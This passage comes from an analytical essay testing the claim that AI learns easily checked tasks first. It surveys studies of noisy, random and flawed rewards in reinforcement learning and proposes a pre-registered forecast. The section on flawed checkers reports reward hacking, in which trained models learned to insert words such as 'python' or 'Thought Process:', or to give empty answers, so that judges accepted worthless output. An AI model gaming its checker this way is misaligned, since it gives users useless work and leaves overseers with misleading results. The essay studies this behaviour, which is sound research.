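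Rad and colleagues also argue mathematically that random mistakes slow learning without changing the final result, as long as $J$ is above zero. Their runs were too short to test this. If they are right, a developer can make up for a bad check with more computation, and the check's quality affects how soon AI learns a task but not whether it does.

$J$ alone doesn't determine the result, because two checkers with a $J$ of 0.3 gave different results. In this experiment, wrongly rejecting good programs did less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also varied the two rates separately, concludes that its results don't show that either error is generally worse. Training in that study tolerated a lot of noise. The best average test score in a run was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were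 50%. Most settings had only one run, and reporting each run's best score favors runs whose scores fluctuate more.

The amount of noise that makes training fail also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one of them, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for some of the training questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. With 50% reversed it learned nothing, as $J$ predicts. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with only 30% reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and training should only have been slower.

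There is less evidence for the other predictions. In one study in the survey, models trained without an answer key, treating the answer they gave most often as correct. This kind of training tends to collapse. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems was enough to prevent the collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. The survey describes no experiment that only delayed the checker's verdicts.

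The Manufactoria experiment remains the clearest test of partial credit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran into the same problem with long arithmetic expressions whose answers have many decimal places. Models almost never got such an answer exactly right, so pass-or-fail training was unstable. Training became more stable when the researchers switched to a score that rose as the answer got closer. This fits the prediction, though they don't give figures for the pass-or-fail runs.

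### Improvement from a coin toss

The most serious evidence against the causal claim appeared in June 2025. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with several different rewards. The runs also used the same training problems, except that the one rewarding wrong answers used only the problems on which the most common answer was wrong. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved whatever they rewarded:

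| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives a $J$ of 0, so it should have produced no gain. Rewarding only a particular wrong answer can't give a $J$ above 0, because right answers never earn the reward. Yet the coin toss produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct checking, and rewarding the wrong answer produced more than four-fifths.

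If the causal claim is that a model can improve only when the check carries information about correctness, this result refutes it. It also weakens older evidence, because someone who had seen only the 29.1-point gain would have credited all of it to the answer key, when most of it was available without one. The result is compatible with the weaker claim that better checks produce larger gains, because rewarding correct answers still produced the largest gain. But that claim doesn't explain why rewarding answers at random worked better than rewarding boxed answers.

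The effect was much smaller in other models and on a newer test. Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly did not improve or got worse with wrong or random rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's training data had been collected, correct checking clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

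#### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthened a useful habit the model already had, which was writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, although it had no way to run it. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 35.0% of the ones without code. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. Making the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the benefit without any training, raising its score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

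They also suggest how random rewards could reinforce a habit. The training algorithm limits how much one update can change the probability of a word, typically by no more than 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%. For a word at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore restricts increases for rare choices more than for common ones, so random rewards could gradually strengthen what the model already tends to do.

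Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation independently in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and disagree with it. They trained the same model on random rewards with and without the limit. It often improved without the limit and sometimes got worse with it. The limit also affected at most 0.2% of the model's word choices, which seems too few to explain a 20-point gain. Shao and colleagues had found that runs without the limit vary a lot by chance, so a handful of runs can't settle the question, but the limit alone is no longer a convincing explanation.

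#### Memorised answers

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had seen MATH-500. They showed it the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any problem. If random rewards only help a model retrieve memorised answers, they should not help on unpublished problems.

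That is a new prediction of the kind Lakatos asked for, and it came true when the researchers tested it. They trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards improved it little or not at all, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, later got a different result on newly generated problems. They took published snapshots of OLMo from throughout its training and trained each one separately on arithmetic word problems. A snapshot from early in mid-training, a late stage with more carefully chosen text, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. The model couldn't have memorised these problems, so memorisation isn't the whole explanation.

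But the effect varied widely across 12 mid-training snapshots. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three snapshots gained more than 10.

#### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. A strong model gets most of its attempts right, so a coin toss rewards few wrong ones and does little damage. They report gains for a strong version of Llama and for QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, but little gain for a weaker Qwen model. These gains show that the effect isn't limited to one model family, but they are weaker evidence against memorisation, because Chen and colleagues say that the models used to make the strong Llama had seen MATH-500.

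The explanation is also incomplete, because it covers why there is little damage but not why there is any benefit. Shao and colleagues had already pointed out that if most of the rewarded attempts are right, most of the penalised ones are too.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the attempts determines how much a model gains from training. They stored sets of attempts with random rewards and trained an earlier and a later OLMo snapshot on each set. The later snapshot gained 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. Because both snapshots trained on the same attempts and rewards, the difference must have come from the snapshots.

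In one experiment, the problems were random strings of text with no right answer, so no check could have given the model any information about correctness. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Something in the instruction apparently brought out abilities the model already had, but nobody has shown how.

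### The causal claim after the coin toss

To find out what a check contributes, researchers have to compare training with correct rewards to training with random ones, not just to the model before training. Three of the studies allow this:

| Model and task | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python programs | 8.0 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
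| OLMo 2, early in pretraining, arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 2, end of pretraining, arithmetic | 79.5 | 4.3 | 75.2 |

A proponent who adopts this comparison isn't making an ad hoc rescue, because the revised claim could easily fail. It would fail if random rewards regularly did as well as correct ones on new problems that a model can sometimes solve, but so far they haven't. Most reports of training gains don't include a run with random rewards, so they can't be used as evidence for the revised claim.

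Chen and colleagues mention a simpler objection by Oertell and colleagues, who think the gains from random rewards come from measurement flaws. In Oertell's experiments, random rewards didn't consistently help. If they are right, the reported gains aren't evidence against the causal claim. But the gain among OLMo snapshots on new problems makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to measurement flaws.

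### New abilities or more reliable ones

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that the gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The same may be true of some gains from correct rewards. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 90%. The untrained model already had a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so training made an existing ability reliable.

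This matters for the verifiability thesis because, if training against a check only makes existing abilities reliable, then pretraining determines which tasks a model can learn, and the check determines only which of those it learns to do reliably.

Rad and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this view. In their equations, training multiplies the probability of each kind of solution, so a kind that starts at zero stays at zero. They also cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that such training mainly improves a model's first attempt, while the range of problems it can solve in many attempts may shrink. But the equations treat each problem separately, so they leave out the possibility that practice on an easy problem makes a solution to a harder one more likely, as happened with Prakash and Buvanesh's star-shaped networks.

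Some experiments suggest that training can add abilities. On fresh arithmetic, Wu and colleagues' trained Qwen model scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Sixteen attempts is an easy standard to beat, however, and Llama didn't beat it. The Manufactoria result is stronger, because the trained model solved every puzzle in a family where the untrained model had failed each one 128 times. Both tasks are narrow, so the results show that training can add abilities but not how often it does.

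An average score can also hide a loss. Gupta and Joshi report a study of three models that trained on their own most common answers. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet their first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Supplying a missing checker

Researchers can also build a check where there was none. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 small programs that generate problems and check the answers. The program for integration, for example, picks a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate. Because it starts with the function, it can check the answer without being able to integrate. Each program also makes its problems harder as the model improves.

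The experiment started with a small model that had already trained against checks for over 20,000 hours of chip time and was no longer improving much. Training on the new problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the old training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing.

This shows that building checks is worth a developer's time, but it is a poor test of the causal claim. The gain could have come from the new checks, the new problems that came with them, or the automatic adjustment of difficulty. A cleaner test would be to train a model on the same 400 kinds of problem by having it imitate worked solutions, and compare the results with those from training with the checks.

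Cleaner comparisons, which improve the check but keep the problems the same, have found smaller effects. Rule-based checkers often reject a correct answer because of its format, such as "1/2" where the key has "0.5". According to Gupta and Joshi, having a small model review these rejections added 2.6 to 2.8 points. Another checker was far more accurate than the usual one, but using it in training added only 0.8 points. This is roughly consistent with Rad and colleagues' table, where going from a $J$ of 0.7 to a perfect check added just 2.2 points. Improving a check that is already fairly good doesn't seem to help much.

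Medical advice is closer to the tasks that people call hard to verify. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Gunjal and colleagues, who trained models on medical questions using rubrics. The model scored 35.9 on a health benchmark when the rubrics' writers had expert reference answers, and 32.0 when they didn't. So better checks helped in this field too, though one comparison on one benchmark is weak evidence.

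### Training against a flawed checker

A checker that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous than one that errs at random, because a model can learn to cause the mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python". The model reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound checker but ended at 0.6% with this one, because it had learned to write "python" instead of doing the arithmetic. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

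AI judges have weaknesses like this that nobody planted. One judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs had become "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In these runs, the judges gave high rewards to worthless answers.

A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the result of training. Rad and colleagues' model still improved when the checker accepted 70% of wrong programs at random. A flaw that affects hardly any answers at the start can do far more harm if the model can learn to trigger it. But some systematic flaws do little harm. Weak tests for a set of Python problems gave one model about 8 points of undeserved reward without changing its accuracy on other problems, and the undeserved share didn't grow over 800 training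 steps.

#### Prediction or excuse

A proponent can treat these failures as evidence for the thesis, since the checkers were bad and the models didn't learn the task. Whether this is fair depends on when the proponent found out that the checker was bad. A checker's accuracy gives some warning. In one comparison, judges that were right no more than 81% of the time made a model worse, and judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But one reward model withstood deliberate attacks before it was used in training, and the model being trained still found a way to fool it. If the failed training is the only evidence that the checker was bad, blaming the checker is circular.

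In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the damage depended on how much a trigger raised the expected reward and how often the model produced it before training. Researchers can estimate both in advance for any trigger they know about, so a proponent of the claim could predict which flawed checkers will ruin training. But triggers are hard to find. Few people would think to test a mathematics judge with an empty answer unless they had heard of a judge accepting one.

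Another description of the same failures is that the AI perfectly learned the checkable task, which was to produce text that the judge accepts. Under this description, the thesis correctly predicts reward hacking. But it then predicts only that AI will learn to satisfy checks. Forecasting when AI will give good medical advice requires a further claim about how closely the check tracks the advice's quality. A proponent has to use the same description whether training succeeds or fails.

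How well a check tracks quality may also change as models improve. *The Verification Horizon* argues that training widens the gap between what a reward measures and what people want, and that no fixed reward stays effective as models get better. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. They think checkers with a key may also get worse during training, but say this is still mostly a hypothesis. If it is true, anyone who calls a task verifiable has to say for which models, and test the checker again for newer ones.

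A developer can limit the damage by using a perfect checker at some steps, though this takes extra resources. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one at every tenth step was enough to get a model past a plateau. Preventing a collapse required one at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### What a fixed task leaves out

These experiments support the causal claim because they hold everything except the check constant. For the same reason, they can't show that checkability decides which tasks AI learns first. A farmer who gets more wheat from the fertilised half of a field has shown that fertiliser works, but rainfall may still be the main reason one country grows more wheat than another. Among real tasks, the training material, the difficulty and the money companies spend all vary along with the check.

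Mao and colleagues trained OLMo snapshots from different points in pretraining on the same arithmetic with the same perfect checker. The early snapshot gained 0.4 points and the one from the end of pretraining gained 79.5, so what the model had already learned from text accounted for nearly all of the difference. The success rate before training didn't show how much a snapshot would improve, since two that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

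The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Researchers usually take a task with an excellent check and make the check worse, because they need the original check to measure the result. They can't easily do this for business strategy, where there is no answer key to corrupt and no agreed way to tell whether the model has improved.

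## A version of the thesis that evidence could refute

To show that AI learns checkable tasks first, researchers have to compare different tasks, and they have to settle the terms before they know the results. A proponent of the verifiability thesis could commit to a forecast like this one:

> We have published a list of 40 pairs of tasks that people can already do. The two tasks in each pair take an experienced person about the same time, have about the same amount of training material and will get the same training budget, but our raters found one much easier to check. By the end of 2029, AI will have matched experienced people at the easier-to-check task first in about 75% of the pairs. If it has done so in 25 or fewer of the 40 pairs, we were wrong.

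The numbers are only an example. A proponent could choose others, as long as they do it in advance.

### What each clause rules out

The published list prevents people from picking examples afterwards, which would otherwise be easy because the supply of tasks is endless. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce open problems at will, such as finding the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of π, though hardly any of them deserve attention. Critics and proponents of the thesis could therefore each compile a long list of problems, unsolved or solved by AI, to support their view.

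Counts of successes are hard to interpret without such a list. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover about 9% of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. Here we at least know how many problems the model was given. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Tao's complaint that usually "successes are announced and failures are not". For this benchmark, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the paper reports how every model did on all 68.

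The list contains only tasks that people can already do, so nobody can explain a failure by calling the task impossible.

Raters score the tasks before anyone trains a model on them, so a proponent can't decide after a failure that the check was bad. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, show that this is feasible on a large scale. They had AI models rate 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, on eight scales. The first scale covers how the result can be verified, from contested professional judgment, such as the outcome of psychotherapy, to definite checks, such as whether code compiles. When three models rated the same tasks, their overall scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90.

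Part of that agreement is about which tasks need a body, because those automatically score zero. The raters may also have read a lot about what AI is good at. If this influenced their scores, the measure would partly reflect AI's past success. To test this, people who know the work but not the state of AI could rate a sample of the tasks.

The forecast also needs a standard of success that is separate from the check used in training. Otherwise a model that learned to fool its checker would count as having learned the task. A second panel of experienced workers could judge finished work without knowing whether it came from an AI or a person. On the harder-to-check tasks, even good human work will sometimes fail, as it did when software maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that people had already merged. A fixed pass mark of, say, 80% would therefore make AI appear to learn those tasks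 later than it did. A fairer standard would count a task as learned when the panel accepts AI work as often as work by experienced people.

The deadline means that a proponent can't answer every failure with "not yet".

The controls are needed because checkability tends to come with other advantages. In the study by Lu and colleagues, tasks that were easy to solve were usually easy to judge, so a comparison without matching would attribute to checkability what was due to the tasks being easy. Matching tasks by how long they take people only partly solves this, since a few things that people do instantly have been hard for AI. The tasks also need to be matched on training material and spending.

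The first results on the Erdős problems show how much spending can matter when the check stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems with a budget of $300 per problem. With bigger budgets, repeated attempts and changes to the setup, it solved 5, at a total cost of over $220,000. Outsiders can't see how much companies spend on training for a particular task, so researchers may have to train an open model themselves and give each task the same budget.

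Finally, the 75% figure prevents a proponent from claiming success if the more checkable task comes first in only 21 of 40 pairs. Stating in advance the count at which the thesis fails prevents a later argument about what the result means.

### Order instead of proportion

The forecast is about which of two tasks comes first, whereas Wei's law says that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability. Taken literally, that means

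$$E = kV$$

where $E$ is ease of training, $V$ is verifiability and $k$ is a constant. A task that is twice as verifiable should be twice as easy to train.

Suppose three tasks have verifiability scores of 1, 2 and 3, and take 60, 30 and 20 hours of training. If ease means one divided by the training time, the law is exactly right. But another researcher might rate the same tasks 1, 4 and 9. Those scores put the tasks in the same order, but they make the law false. Wei doesn't say which set is correct. Someone who said that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C would have the same problem, because in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50.

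Money could supply the missing scale, since $2 is twice $1, but the resulting measure would ignore how accurate a check is and make Wei's law almost certainly false. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts an outcome as verifiable by people if checking it costs less than the most anyone would pay for the check. One could extend this by calling a task twice as verifiable when its check costs half as much. Under this measure, if a model spends one cent of computing on each attempt, cutting the cost of the check from 0.1 cents to 0.001 cents makes the task 100 times more verifiable but lowers the total cost per attempt by only 9%.

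A claim about order avoids all this, because it needs only a judgment about which of two tasks is easier to check. Any two scales that rank the tasks in the same order lead to the same prediction.

Two tasks are still difficult to rank when one has a faster check and the other a more accurate one. Raters could avoid this by using only pairs in which one task is at least as good on all five of Wei's properties and clearly better on one or more. Finding 40 such pairs would take longer, but nobody could later change the properties' weights to suit the result.

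### Forty pairs

One pair might be matching a month of bank statements to a company's accounts and summarising a month of customer complaints for its managers. Each might take an experienced office worker three hours. A program can check the matching, because every payment either has a matching entry or doesn't. Someone has to read the complaints to judge the summary.

If the more checkable task really comes first 75% of the time, we should expect 30 out of 40. The count will vary by luck, and the chance of getting 25 or fewer is

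$$P(X \le 25) = \sum_{k=0}^{25} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.75^{k}\, 0.25^{40-k} \approx 0.054$$

So a count of 25 or fewer would happen only about 5% of the time, and it tells against this version of the thesis. If checkability made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and 26 or more would come up about 4% of the time. The cut-off therefore separates the two possibilities fairly well. It doesn't separate every pair of possibilities, as this table shows:

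| How often the more checkable task really comes first | Expected count | Chance of 25 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 96% |
| 60% | 24 | 68% |
| 75% | 30 | 5% |
| 90% | 36 | less than 0.01% |

A count of 25 would count against the 75% version but not against a prediction of 60%. A count of 26 would be good evidence that checkability matters, but it wouldn't show that the figure is as high as 75%, because a true figure of 60% would produce 26 or more nearly a third of the time.

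#### Ties and unsolved pairs

Ties are likely because researchers will usually test each new model on the whole list at once and may find that it can suddenly do both tasks in a pair. The simplest rule is to leave ties out and lower the cut-off. If 30 pairs remain, the cut-off could be 18, since a count of 18 or fewer would occur about 5% of the time under the 75% version. If checkability made no difference, the count would still reach 19 or more, and the thesis would pass by luck, 10% of the time. With only 20 pairs left and a cut-off of 11, that chance would rise to 25%.

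A proponent should therefore say beforehand how many ties would make the test inconclusive. Many ties would still suggest that AI gets better at both kinds of task together.

If AI has learned only one task in a pair by the deadline, the pair counts, since we know which came first. If it has learned neither, we don't yet know the order, so the researchers should leave the pair out and report how many they excluded for this reason.

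Luck can also decide which task in a pair a model solves first. When Epoch AI made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, the model solved one Erdős problem in all six tries and another in only one of three. With a single attempt at each, it might easily have failed the second problem and then solved it a month later. The order would be more reliable if a task counted as solved only when the model succeeded in most of several attempts.

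#### Imperfect matching

Bad matching can do more damage than bad luck. Suppose checkability makes no difference, but in 16 of the 40 pairs the more checkable task also has far more training material, and this lets AI learn it first 90% of the time. The expected count is then

$$0.9 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 24 = 26.4$$

and the thesis would pass more often than not. A mismatch in the other direction could make a true thesis fail. Adding more pairs wouldn't help if they had the same fault. The researchers could publish their figures on time, data and spending for every task, so that critics could leave out the worst matches and see whether the result holds.

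The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. In the economic model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data from one task helps to automate similar ones, and something like this probably happens in AI training. If the list included four pairs about bookkeeping, they might all have the same result for the same reason. With ten groups of four pairs and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, both chances of error would rise from about 5% to between 10% and 12%. A varied list is therefore better than 40 pairs from one profession.

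### Studies that come close

No published study meets this standard. Several have some of the parts.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) has the best control for human working time. METR timed people on software and research tasks, then scored the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was novel or the work needed real-time coordination. AI agents did worse on messier tasks than the time people took would predict. But on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks.

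Messiness isn't the same as being hard to check, and the tasks covered little of the messiness range, with an average score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. The study is more useful for showing why a forecast has to define "sooner". Suppose success rises from 30% to 70% on tidy tasks and from 10% to 50% on messy ones over the same period. Both groups improve at the same rate, but the tidy tasks reach 50% first.

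METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the research to other fields. It measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the result as broadly similar doubling rates across nine domains. Similar rates would count against the thesis if some of the domains had much better checks than others, but these are benchmark tasks, and nearly all benchmarks are easy to check.

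Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison across benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They studied 60 benchmarks to see which ones "saturate", meaning that the top models' scores become too close to tell apart. One of their hypotheses was that closed formats such as multiple choice would saturate faster than open-ended ones, but they found no meaningful difference between 28 closed and 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age. A benchmark's age and the size of its test set predicted saturation much better.

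This is a failed prediction if we treat a closed answer format as a sign of easy checking. But the format isn't a very good sign, since a computer program is an open-ended answer and a set of tests can check it in seconds. Akhtar and colleagues also excluded benchmarks with ambiguous scoring, which probably removed many of the hardest to check.

Saturation is a poor measure of success as well. Their index is

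$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by an estimate of the random error in that gap. Take a test with 400 questions. If the top five models score between 76% and 80%, the index is 0.91. If they score between 36% and 40%, it is 0.93. So a benchmark on which every model fails most of the questions can come out as slightly more saturated than one on which the models do well.

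Majumdar dealt with that problem by looking at the top scores along with the index. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores, while scores on most of the writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum. The thesis would lead us to expect this, but there were few writing benchmarks, and the comparison did not match the tasks for difficulty or training material. A judge who almost never gives full marks would also keep the top score low, however good the writing was.

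The occupational study has the advance ratings that these studies lack, but no results to compare them with. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave that comparison to later research. Their overall score would also be the wrong one to use, because it averages verification with seven other scales, such as whether a computer can easily simulate the task. Marriage and family therapists score a few points above the median occupation, even though psychotherapy outcomes are the rubric's example of something hard to verify. About 44% of all tasks score zero because they require a physical body. This lowers the median, which is probably why the therapists end up above it.

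A test would have to compare tasks that differ on the verification scale but match on the other seven. That will be hard because tasks that are easy to check tend to suit AI training in other ways too. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight scales.

The results could come from studies like *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). In that study, experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the same database. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper describes this as a "rising tide", a continuous improvement across many tasks at once, and reports little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas.

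Combining these evaluations with the verification ratings would bring us much closer to a real test, because people would judge success and each task would have an estimate of how long it takes a human. The ratings date from 2026, so only evaluations of later models would test a forecast. The test would still need to control for training material and company spending.

### How Wei's forecast stands

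*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will solve the solvable problems with all five properties in "the next few years". If that means three years, the deadline is July 2028, so the forecast can't have failed yet and we can only assess progress so far.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a year was four.

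A list fixed in advance shows a similar pattern. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of its 68 Erdős problems were solved between August and 29 October 2026. The count includes any solutions found without AI, but many of the 17 came from OpenAI's October release.

But Wei wrote "any solvable problem", so a single exception would refute the forecast. The 32 successes leave 68 of djbinder's 100 problems. If models solved 32% of the remaining problems every six months, about 20 would still be unsolved in July 2028. The real number could be higher, because models may have solved the easiest problems first, or lower, because the models are improving.

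It isn't clear that any of those 20 would count as an exception. Some might have no proof. A proponent could also say that a pass-or-fail proof checker doesn't provide continuous reward, but then the 32 successes can't count in the forecast's favour either, because the same checkers judged them.

The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* would make a better list for scoring Wei's prediction in 2028. Each problem has no known solution when it is added, but comes with a program that can check a proposed one. Someone would need to record now which problems have all five properties.

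#### Successes without a comparison

As with the benchmarks, even a perfect record on djbinder's 100 problems would only weakly support the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first, because the problems are almost equally checkable.

Suppose a rival theory holds that AI is getting better at all intellectual work because models are larger and companies spend more on them. It also predicts a lot of solved mathematics problems. We can put rough numbers on this with Bayes's rule:

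$$\frac{P(\text{thesis} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{thesis})}{P(\text{rival})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{thesis})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{rival})}$$

Suppose someone thinks the two theories are equally likely, and that the chance of at least 30 solved problems by now was 80% under the thesis and 60% under the rival. Seeing that result should raise their confidence in the thesis only from 50% to 57%. If the chance under the rival had been 5%, their confidence should rise to 94%. To get a result that unlikely under the rival, we would have to compare mathematics with equally demanding work that is hard to check, and find that AI had made much less progress on the work that is hard to check.

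The mathematical results allow one small comparison. A counterexample is often easier to check than a proof. For example, to refute the claim that every number of a certain kind is even, you only need to produce an odd number of that kind. So if ease of checking decided which results AI gets first, we might expect counterexamples to make up a larger share of AI's results than of people's. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's share was similar in OpenAI's October release, where Leech and colleagues counted 78 out of 372, or 21%.

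This is mild evidence against the prediction about order. A proponent can reply that Lean checks a long proof as reliably as it checks a counterexample, so the two were equally checkable. That seems right for proofs in Lean, though only 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof.

### Is this still what proponents meant?

A proponent may object that nobody claimed anything so exact. Wei and Karpathy wrote short posts about a pattern they had noticed, and their advice to ask whether a job has a good check might still be useful even if the more checkable task came first in only 24 of 40 pairs.

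The forecast may go further than what proponents of the thesis wrote, but not by much. Karpathy's version, in which many other tasks lag behind the verifiable ones, is already a claim about order. The forecast adds how often checkable tasks come first, by when, and compared with which tasks. Someone who finds 75% too strong can choose 60%, although it would then take about 265 pairs, instead of 40, to tell the thesis from a coin toss with a 5% chance of error either way. Someone who won't accept any figure above 50% no longer believes that checkable tasks tend to come first.

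If the 75% version failed, some looser versions could still be true. But if several well-matched lists all gave results close to 50%, there would be no tendency for the rule of thumb to describe.

Another possible defence is that a law can be useful even if it is nearly true by definition. Liang says this about the model of novelty and human effort, and compares it to Amdahl's law in computing. If a fraction $p$ of a program's work can be split among $N$ processors, the program runs faster by a factor of

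$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

With 90% of the work split among 10 processors, the program runs about 5.3 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times as fast. This is only algebra, but it is useful to engineers because they can measure $p$, the share of the work that can be split, before they buy the processors.

Liang also lists five assumptions behind the model and explains what would follow if each one failed. For example, if an AI kept learning while it worked on a task, human effort might grow much more slowly than the model predicts. Liang describes the model's sharpest prediction as the one "most likely to be wrong".

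A defender of the verifiability thesis could take the same approach and present it as a way of thinking about AI training, without claiming anything about which tasks AI masters first. They would then have to stop citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence for it, just as nobody cites a fast program as evidence for Amdahl's law.
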